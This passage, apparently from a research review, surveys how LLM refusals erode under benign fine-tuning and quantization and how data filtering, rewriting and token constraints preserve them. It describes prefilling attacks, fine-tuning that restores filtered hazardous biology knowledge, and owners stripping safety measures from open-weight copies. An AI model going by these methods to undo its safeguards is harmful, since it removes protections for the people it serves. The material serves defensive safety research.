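At the higher rate, Llama 3 8B answered 20 percent of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B 19 percent and Mistral 7B 79 percent, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets. Mistral already answered 65.5 percent on one of the test sets before any fine-tuning.

Some models lose almost no safety during later fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to sort news articles by topic, at a learning rate close to the lower one in the DataRx experiments. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 7 to 8 percent on one test set, and its safety improved slightly on two others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two models to summarise conversations. The share of harmful requests answered rose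 from 1.5 to 23.4 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent for Gemma 1.1 7B. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in another Gemma model, Gemma 2 2B, after training on school mathematics.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore reduce a model's measured safety by between zero and tens of percentage points, depending on the model, the data and the settings. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a reason to test a fine-tuned Gemma 4, but they can't be used to predict how much safety it would lose.

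### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusals are fragile because safety tuning mostly changes the first few words of an answer. To measure this, they compared tuned models with their base versions token by token. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer that another model had written, and fed both versions the request and the beginning of the answer. At each position k, they calculated how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

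Dₖ = Σ P_tuned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [P_tuned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ÷ P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the answer's tokens so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. This is the KL divergence again, but at one position instead of over whole answers.

Tuning can change how a model starts an answer much more than how it continues one. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I can't") and "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, and the tuned model 98 and 2 percent. The divergence at the first position is 0.98 × ln 9.8 + 0.02 × ln 0.022, or about 2.2. Now suppose the answer already begins "Sure, here is", and the base model gives one next token a 90 percent chance. If the tuned model gives that token 88 percent, the divergence is only about 0.002.

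In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the measured divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When asked to do something harmful, the tuned Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the tuned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

To test whether those openings are enough on their own, Qi, Panda and colleagues made the base models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Llama's share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, and Gemma's from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned in pre-training that web text that starts with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to do what was asked. Safety tuning can therefore succeed by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

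Ordinary training methods give the model no reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. In reinforcement learning, once the model's answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful answers left for training to correct partway through.

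The same concentration may make refusals easy to lose. Most ordinary training examples start answering immediately, and learning them can make the model more likely to do so for any request. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the opening tokens most, but they mainly measured this with harmful training examples and are more tentative about harmless ones.

Their remedy is to train the model to refuse in the middle of an answer. A "safety recovery example" consists of a request, the first k tokens of a bad answer, and then a refusal. One about Joan Petty might read "Joan's home number is 555 I can't give out a private person's number." Training minimises

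−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the bad answer)

In half of the examples k was zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest, k was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests in this form. They mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

They then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let each model continue. The original produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time and the retrained model 2.8 percent. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0 and 4.5 percent. In a general test of answer quality against an older OpenAI model, the retrained model won 49.5 percent of comparisons and the original 51.8 percent. The retrained model also lost less of its safety than the original when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data.

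*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organises preference training in stages, which strengthens its effect on later parts of the answer. On a per-token measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text, standard DPO averaged 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the staged version averaged 9.0 across three models.

### Other explanations

If the opening tokens matter as much as this account claims, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a training objective that resists changes to the first five tokens much more strongly than changes to later ones. After training on the summarising task, Llama 2 answered 3.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 23.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and its summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7. The trade-off was worse on school mathematics, where accuracy fell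 from 41.7 to 37.4 percent while the share of harmful requests answered fell only from 3.3 to 2.0 percent.

This is good evidence that the opening tokens play a part, but it doesn't show that the model can't detect harm further into an answer. At various points in a harmful answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and recorded the model's internal state there. The further the harmful answer had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished it from a harmless one. So the model may detect the harm but still continue once it has started to comply.

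*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the internal route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and why developers can restore them. The paper also lists explanations from earlier work, such as a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive settings and the shape of the loss function around the tuned weights. According to *Addition by Subtraction*, safe behaviour is also vulnerable because it depends on a small share of a model's neurons.

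Li and colleagues' results support the idea that particular examples cause much of the damage. They ranked the examples in Alpaca, all harmless on the surface, by how closely the model's internal response to each one resembled its response to harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 3.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another test set. It answered 18.5 percent after training on 1,000 random examples, 39 percent after training on the 1,000 ranked most damaging, and none after training on the 1,000 ranked safest.

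These explanations can all be partly right. The examples influence which way training moves the model, the learning rate influences how far it moves, and the change may first become visible in the opening words. The experiments use different models and data, so they can't show which factor matters most.

### Fine-tuning without losing the refusals

A developer can start by lowering the learning rate, which has no drawback except perhaps some lost accuracy, and can run the same safety test before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have also tried filtering the training data, adding safety examples to it and restricting what the training can change.

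Filtering the fine-tuning data helps, but only modestly. Li and colleagues removed the examples that they ranked as most damaging from programming, medical and mathematics datasets, and compared this with removing examples at random. After fine-tuning on the programming data, Qwen2.5 7B answered 31.5 percent of DirectHarm4 requests with filtering and 37.5 percent with random removal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 10.3 and 14.5 percent. Filtering the mathematics data made almost no difference for the two Llama models. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed, and ranking the whole of Alpaca took half an hour on one graphics card, so a small developer can easily do it.

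Adding safety examples can help much more, or do harm. In the 2023 study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. This cut the share of the most harmful answers from 31.8 percent to around 20 percent, still far above the original model's 5.5 percent. The DataRx experiments added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from either of two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the average share of harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on the seven tasks.

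| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Using random examples from BeaverTails made all three models worse than using no safety examples, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to noise in the collection. DataRx avoids this by selecting examples based on the model's own answers. It has the model answer each harmful request in the collection, then compares the model's internal response to that answer with its internal response to the reference refusal. It selects the requests with the largest gap, because the model learns little from requests it already refuses.

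Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because DataRx considers only examples in which a harmful request is refused. A fairer comparison is another method that also kept only such examples and then balanced them by topic. It left Llama 3 at 27.9 percent with BeaverTails, about twice DataRx's figure, but at 6.0 percent with Aegis, so the selection method matters much less when the collection is good.

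Task accuracy mostly stayed within about 2 percentage points, although Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 54.4 to 51.2 percent with the BeaverTails examples. The models also tended to refuse more harmless requests in XSTest as they became safer. Safety was worse than average after fine-tuning on programming. With the Aegis examples that DataRx chose, Llama 3 still answered 15 percent of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 answered 12.9 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for Qwen2.5 with randomly chosen Aegis examples.

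PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restricts the fine-tuning itself. It compares a safety-tuned model with its base version on harmful requests and picks the 50 tokens whose probability safety tuning raised most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". During fine-tuning, it penalizes changes in these tokens' probabilities relative to the original safety-tuned model and leaves the other tokens largely free. To check the choice of tokens, Wang and colleagues raised the probabilities of all 50 in a base model. Its share of harmful answers fell from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while raising 50 random tokens made almost no difference.

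Most of the tests used models fine-tuned on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, as might happen if a developer collected data carelessly. One other test used clean data. The harmful requests in these experiments come from HarmBench.

| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PACT | Harmful answered, ordinary | Harmful answered, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 46.4% | 44.2% | 77% | 4% |
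| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 75.6% | 75.8% | 87% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 75.7% | 79.8% | 86% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics, clean data | 90.9% | 88.6% | 8% | 6% |

PACT prevented most of the damage from contaminated data with little downside. With clean data there was hardly any damage to prevent, so using PACT would have lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for very little benefit. Wang and colleagues did not test clean data with settings that weaken refusals anyway, which is the case that matters most to a careful developer. *RefusalGuard*, which aims to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals, comes closer to testing that case. It reports that with this method Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B kept much more of their safety after ordinary mathematics training while remaining competitive at mathematics.

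All these remedies depend on the person fine-tuning the model to apply them, and many altered models circulate without them. They preserve refusals but leave the model able to produce harmful answers, so filtering out harmful text before pre-training may be more durable.

### What quantization does to refusals

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, sixteen at 4 bits, without training on new examples. Developers usually check that the rounded model is nearly as capable as the original, but they may not check whether it refuses the same requests.

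*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, the share of 520 harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose by 4.7 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from a few models, including SmolLM2 1.7B (18.5 points) and Gemma 3 1B (6.2 points). Four of the eight changed by no more than 1.2 points either way.

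Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the average. For Gemma, the outcome changed on 17.7 percent of the requests. The net rise was 6.2 points, so the 4-bit version stopped refusing about 12 percent of the requests and started refusing about 6 percent.

A missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer, because a very small model may misunderstand the request or write nonsense. When Abbas and colleagues used human labels to correct the estimate, harmful answers had risen by 2.6 points, about half of the apparent change. This figure is itself uncertain, since two people labelled only 100 answers and often disagreed. But it is more trustworthy than the keyword search with which researchers often count refusals. An ordinary keyword list found only a third of the refusals in the labelled sample, partly because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe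 that the list didn't contain. (The sample deliberately included such cases. Among the other answers, the list found 60 percent.)

Tests on slightly larger models found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 disguised harmful requests, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, which gave models the start of a harmful answer, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B continued it 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points.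 Qwen3 4B didn't change significantly in either test.

To find out why, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in other ways. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved compliance up or down by a few points, but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the direction of every rounding error reversed the change in behaviour, and applying half of each error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often instead of 10.3. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the llama.cpp software for running models at home, rounds differently and did not change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, so test results for one are weak evidence about the other.

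At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant change in any model's overall rate, though 3 to 10 percent of individual answers changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. Abbas and colleagues found a significant change in only one of their eight models, SmolLM2 1.7B, whose refusal rate rose by 10.2 percentage points. They also found that the 8-bit versions could give different answers depending on which other requests the computer processed in the same batch. A developer who tests hundreds of requests at a time may therefore not get exactly the same answers as a user at home.

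Choosing a different model can improve safety more than avoiding quantization. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests, a wider range than any change from quantization. The two that refused least were medical models without instruction tuning. One of them, Meditron 7B, refused 10.2 percent at 16 bits and 7.3 percent at 4 bits.

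Some developers use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Abbas et al. and Kaya tested only models quantized after training, so their results don't show whether quantization-aware training preserves refusals better. It could help if the training data includes harmful requests and teaches the rounded model to answer them as the original would. But it is also another round of fine-tuning, so it might weaken refusals if the data contains only ordinary requests.

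## Experiments that filter or rewrite harmful text before training

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse, but what the model learned in pre-training stays in the weights, and later fine-tuning can bring it out again. If developers remove dangerous material from the training text, as they try to do with personal data, fine-tuning may have much less to bring out. Researchers have tested this by pre-training models on filtered and unfiltered text. Most of these models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the largest have about 7 billion.

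### Cutting out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they filtered out documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Their full filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked from 15,231 papers on risky subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go into the training data. A classifier then scores the others and rejects any above a threshold. The word search requires so little computation that the whole process adds less than 1 percent to the amount needed for training.

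In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98 percent of the risky documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were risky. The classifier is meant to pick out the harmless ones so they can be kept. For their strict version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the search terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.4 percent in the last part, which had extra scientific text. A milder version used the classifier only in the last part and removed 5.0 percent of the documents there.

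O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never show the model the options together and instead compare the probabilities it gives to each answer. Random guessing would score 25 percent on both versions.

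| Test | Unfiltered | Milder filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Risky biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did hardly better than chance. On multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so by that measure the filter removed only about half of the knowledge. General ability barely changed. However, even the unfiltered model was fairly weak. Gemma 3 4B scores 52.4 percent on the same multiple-choice questions, and the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model trained on as much text as Gemma.

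The filter's main advantage is its lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and report that the filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, a comparison method, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

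Filtering may not stop a determined attacker. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding suitable training text to be the main obstacle, noting that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the text in their attack came from published papers, so someone with enough expertise could collect something similar.

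Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of risky papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer. This limit matters most for models connected to a search engine, although a person who can find the right paper by searching can also read it without the model.

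The experiment compares filtering with circuit breakers, which were used alone or with latent adversarial training. Combining filtering and circuit breakers gave the best protection overall. None of these models had gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment does not compare filtering with ordinary refusals.

### Filtering one token at a time

Removing a whole document also removes the harmless text in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too small to learn much about weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology and everything else.

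To label the tokens, they first used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features, and picked 600 that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Running Gemma on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus.

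Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not reward it for predicting them. For a passage with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss becomes

L = −Σ mₖ × log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where mₖ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The second method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

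Both methods worked better than dropping documents. At 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed the model's predictions of biology papers less than dropping documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. Compared with models trained without filtering, they scored slightly worse on biology and about the same on other subjects. Their answers to health questions included medical words but rarely used them correctly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

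Rathi and Radford estimate that removal made learning medicine 7,000 times less efficient for the largest model, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical papers equally well with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The larger figure is probably rough. If training computation grows with the square of model size, as it does when the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, their largest model used only about 870 times as much computation as their smallest. The 7,000-fold estimate must then rely on extending a trend line beyond the models they trained.

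They also fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after removal as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It took only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the two experiments compared it with different methods and measured recovery differently.

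A model that has never read about a harmful topic may not know to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. After token removal, the model refused about twice as many new health questions as the model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. After document filtering, the model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate.

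The researchers suggest that the model trained with tokens removed was only learning to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a further test, models trained on filtered text had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse only those about one branch of medicine.

### Rewriting harmful pages

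A developer can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it, keeping the subject but changing how the text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the data. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3, for example as lectures or podcasts that explain the dangers. One page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

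All the models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and answered few harmful requests afterwards. To see how well this lasted, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
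| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers in harmful text | About 8% |

This is the most direct evidence that changes to pre-training can make a small model safer than tuning alone can. The gain came from the added material, since deleting every page with any sign of harm made the result slightly worse. Instruction tuning had included plenty of refusals, but their effect did not last.

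The markers in the last row are special tokens, placed at random over 5 percent of each harmful passage. When the model writes an answer, a modified search looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a marker. The timing mattered, because adding the markers only during instruction tuning left the model answering about 30 percent of harmful requests. For an open-weight model, 20 percent may be the more relevant figure, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the modified search.

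The model trained with all the added material scored similarly on standard benchmarks to the one trained on raw web text. *Alignment Pretraining* also adds synthetic text to pre-training and reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

Rewriting can also go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model fill the risky biology papers with false statements, hoping that a model trained on them would find the true facts harder to learn. Training on these papers often raised the trained model's score on risky biology instead. The researchers suspect that the model still learned enough of the vocabulary from the false papers to guess well.

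### Safety verdicts within the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that even safe training text can teach a model to do harm. They tested this by training models with 135 million parameters on descriptions of a small invented world of drugs and their effects. They count a sentence like "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because a patient might need the warning, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it answers someone asking how to cause heart failure.

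Researchers removed all harmful sentences from one training set and rewrote them as warnings in another. In a third, they removed every sentence that mentioned a harmful effect. They then tried to get harmful answers from the tuned models by supplying the first words of an answer or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

| Training text | Harmful answers, opening supplied | Harmful answers, after fine-tuning |
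|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All harmful effects removed | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model had learned from harmless examples to name a drug from its effect, and could also do this for heart failure. Removing every harmful effect from the training data prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The safe and harmful sentences in this invented world state the same fact in a different order, which makes filtering look worse than it would for a subject a developer can remove completely.

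The last row shows Li, Tang and colleagues' own method. They insert a short verdict from a small safety classifier, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent", after every passage of up to about 100 words in the training text. After an unsafe verdict, they add the token that ends a text. The model learns to write these verdicts, and so to stop when its own answer becomes harmful. They then tested the method on real web text, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for a model that had learned to write verdicts only during tuning.

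The method also withstood fine-tuning in tests that assumed a company controls the process, but it gives open-weight models little protection against someone who wants to remove the verdicts. In those tests, the company mixed about 30 examples from the model's original instruction tuning into the customer's data and made the model begin every answer with a verdict. The model answered no harmful requests after training on school mathematics and 7 percent after training on harmful examples, while Maini and colleagues' released model answered more than 75 percent after the harmful training. The owner of a downloaded copy can remove both measures. When Li, Tang and colleagues did so, their model answered 20.75 percent of harmful requests after the mathematics training and 79.5 percent after the harmful training.

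### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from zero to 25 percent.

The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose, but they also became better at recognising it. To make use of this, Li, Chen and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the state away from it while the model generated text. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than the one trained on none, though too large a share reversed the benefit. The researchers report a better balance between low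 toxicity and general ability than they got with instruction tuning or DPO.

Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some must overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i with its nearest neighbour as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, such as informal speech. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the direction for informal speech, and damages that too. In a tiny test model, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell sharply when they became more common. By this account, a model that has read almost no toxic text has no clean direction to push against.

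The experiment kept the amount of clean text fixed, so models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, which may explain part of their improvement on a general knowledge test. The models trained on about a hundredth as much text as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The correction has to be applied while the model is running, and the owner of a downloaded copy can switch it off or reverse it. Without it, a model trained on the added posts writes more toxic text.

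Earlier results suggest that filtering out toxic text only slightly reduces a model's ability to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing the most toxic 9 percent of the Pile lowered three measures of toxic or biased output by 18 percent on average. The model's scores for recognising toxic text fell by only 1 percent, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about toxicity from the remaining text.

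### Knowledge and manner

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford tested a model's knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues tested how it writes, and Maini and colleagues tested whether it complies with harmful requests. Explaining how to alter a virus requires particular facts, which appear in a small share of documents. Insults require no special facts, because a model can learn every word of an insult from harmless text. Models also learn from millions of ordinary examples to comply with requests.

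O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction and tested part of it on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. It was much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant obeys harmful requests. These results support the idea that filtering does little to reduce a model's willingness to obey harmful requests, although both models were small and O'Brien and colleagues did not run the same test on their own models.

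The distinction also explains why filtering and tuning can't replace each other. A filtered model may agree to help with a weapon but give useless instructions, while a tuned model may be able to give useful ones but refuse until someone fine-tunes it. The experiment with the invented world of drugs adds the condition that the filter must remove the knowledge in every form from which the model could work it out.

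### Why personal data is harder to cut out

None of these experiments removed personal data. Filtering should in principle work well for it, because personal data is knowledge, and a model has no general way to work out a stranger's telephone number. But personal data also differs from biology and medicine in ways that affect filtering.

A list of 6,178 terms can find nearly all of the documents on a subject like virology, but personal facts have no distinctive vocabulary and are scattered through ordinary text. Dropping every page that names a private person would remove a large part of the web, including the choir's concert dates along with Joan Petty's telephone number. Token filtering fits the problem better, and removing the tokens is close to what developers already do when they redact a telephone number. Loss masking would be riskier because, although the model would not be trained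 to predict Joan's number, the number would remain in its input and the model could learn from the text that follows.

Mistakes also have different consequences. If a filter misses 2 percent of the documents on virology, the model may still be unable to answer most questions on the subject, because answering them requires facts from many sources. At the same error rate, every telephone number the filter misses is complete and belongs to somebody. As with the drugs, the details that a filter leaves in can also reveal what it removed.

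Personal data is easier to protect in one respect, because an attacker can teach a filtered model biology again from published papers but can't restore Joan's number without already having it. But if a model receives the choir page in its prompt, for example from a search tool, it can repeat the number however well the developer filtered the training text, and only its safety tuning might stop it.

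Even if toxic text may be useful in training, that is a poor reason to leave personal data in. To refuse a request for Joan's telephone number, a model has to treat telephone numbers as private, but her number doesn't need to be in its training data. Redaction removes only the digits and keeps the sentences about telephone numbers. Developers could also teach the refusal during pre-training. Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues include some about privacy violations, but they did not report separate results for privacy.

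## Independent tests and reported failures of released models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can test the model with their own prompts and their own definition of a harmful answer. Such tests are especially useful for Gemma 4, because Google DeepMind reported that the model's safety had improved but published no violation rates. Outsiders have also reported individual failures, including one in which Gemma invented a serious accusation against a United States senator.

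### Differences between models of similar size

Small models of similar size can differ widely in how often they answer harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) reports results for four models with roughly 1 billion parameters on 137 harmful prompts. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tests five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 2,100 inputs each, many of them in unusual forms. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag translated harmful requests into as many as 60 languages and used one of OpenAI's open-weight safety models as the judge.

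| Test | Parameters | Fewest harmful answers | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | 0.8–1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, 5.8% | Qwen3.5 0.8B, 74.5% |
| *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* | 3–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5% | Mistral 7B, 50.1% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 7–8 billion | Apertus v1.5 8B, 2.3% | Olmo 3 7B, 21.5% |

Larger models are sometimes safer than smaller ones in the same family. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models, most from 2024, on 400 harmful requests. Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 11.8 percent of the requests at 0.5 billion parameters, 8.8 percent at 7 billion and 1.8 percent at 72 billion.

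*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Gemma 3. On newly written prompts, the 1-billion-parameter version answered 6.2 percent unsafely and the 27-billion-parameter version 14.5 percent. In a separate set of answers, the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five benchmarks and found no consistent trend with size.

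Among small models, the developer is a better guide to safety than the number of parameters, but models from the same developer also vary. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the Swiss model Apertus 8B gave harmful answers to 10.3 percent of requests, while its successor of the same size, v1.5, did so for 2.3 percent. Qwen3.5 0.8B had the worst result in *SafeTune*, but Qwen3.5 27B stayed below 1 percent in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues and by Deniz and colleagues. Someone choosing a model is therefore better off looking for results on the exact version they plan to use.

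### Why tests of the same model disagree

Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 54.0 percent of the prompts in *SafeTune*, but to only 6.2 percent of those in *SSP-Bench*. The choice of prompts and the definition of a harmful answer probably matter more here than quantization, which is unlikely to explain the gap. The *SafeTune* copies may have been quantized, because they came from Ollama, a service for running models at home that often supplies 4-bit versions, but Abbas and colleagues found that quantization had only a small effect on this model.

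Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. Deniz and colleagues deliberately selected difficult prompts on which models disagreed, because prompts that every model refuses don't help to rank them. The model's failure rate in daily use could therefore differ from 6.2 percent.

Very small models sometimes write nonsense, which is also hard to score. Several of the benchmarks that Shaik and colleagues used score a harmful answer as 0, a safe one as 1 and an ambiguous one as 0.5. A model that writes only nonsense, scored as ambiguous, therefore gets the same average as a model that refuses half of the requests and gives dangerous instructions for the other half. Ambiguous verdicts dominated their results, and the ranking of the models changed substantially when they counted these verdicts differently.

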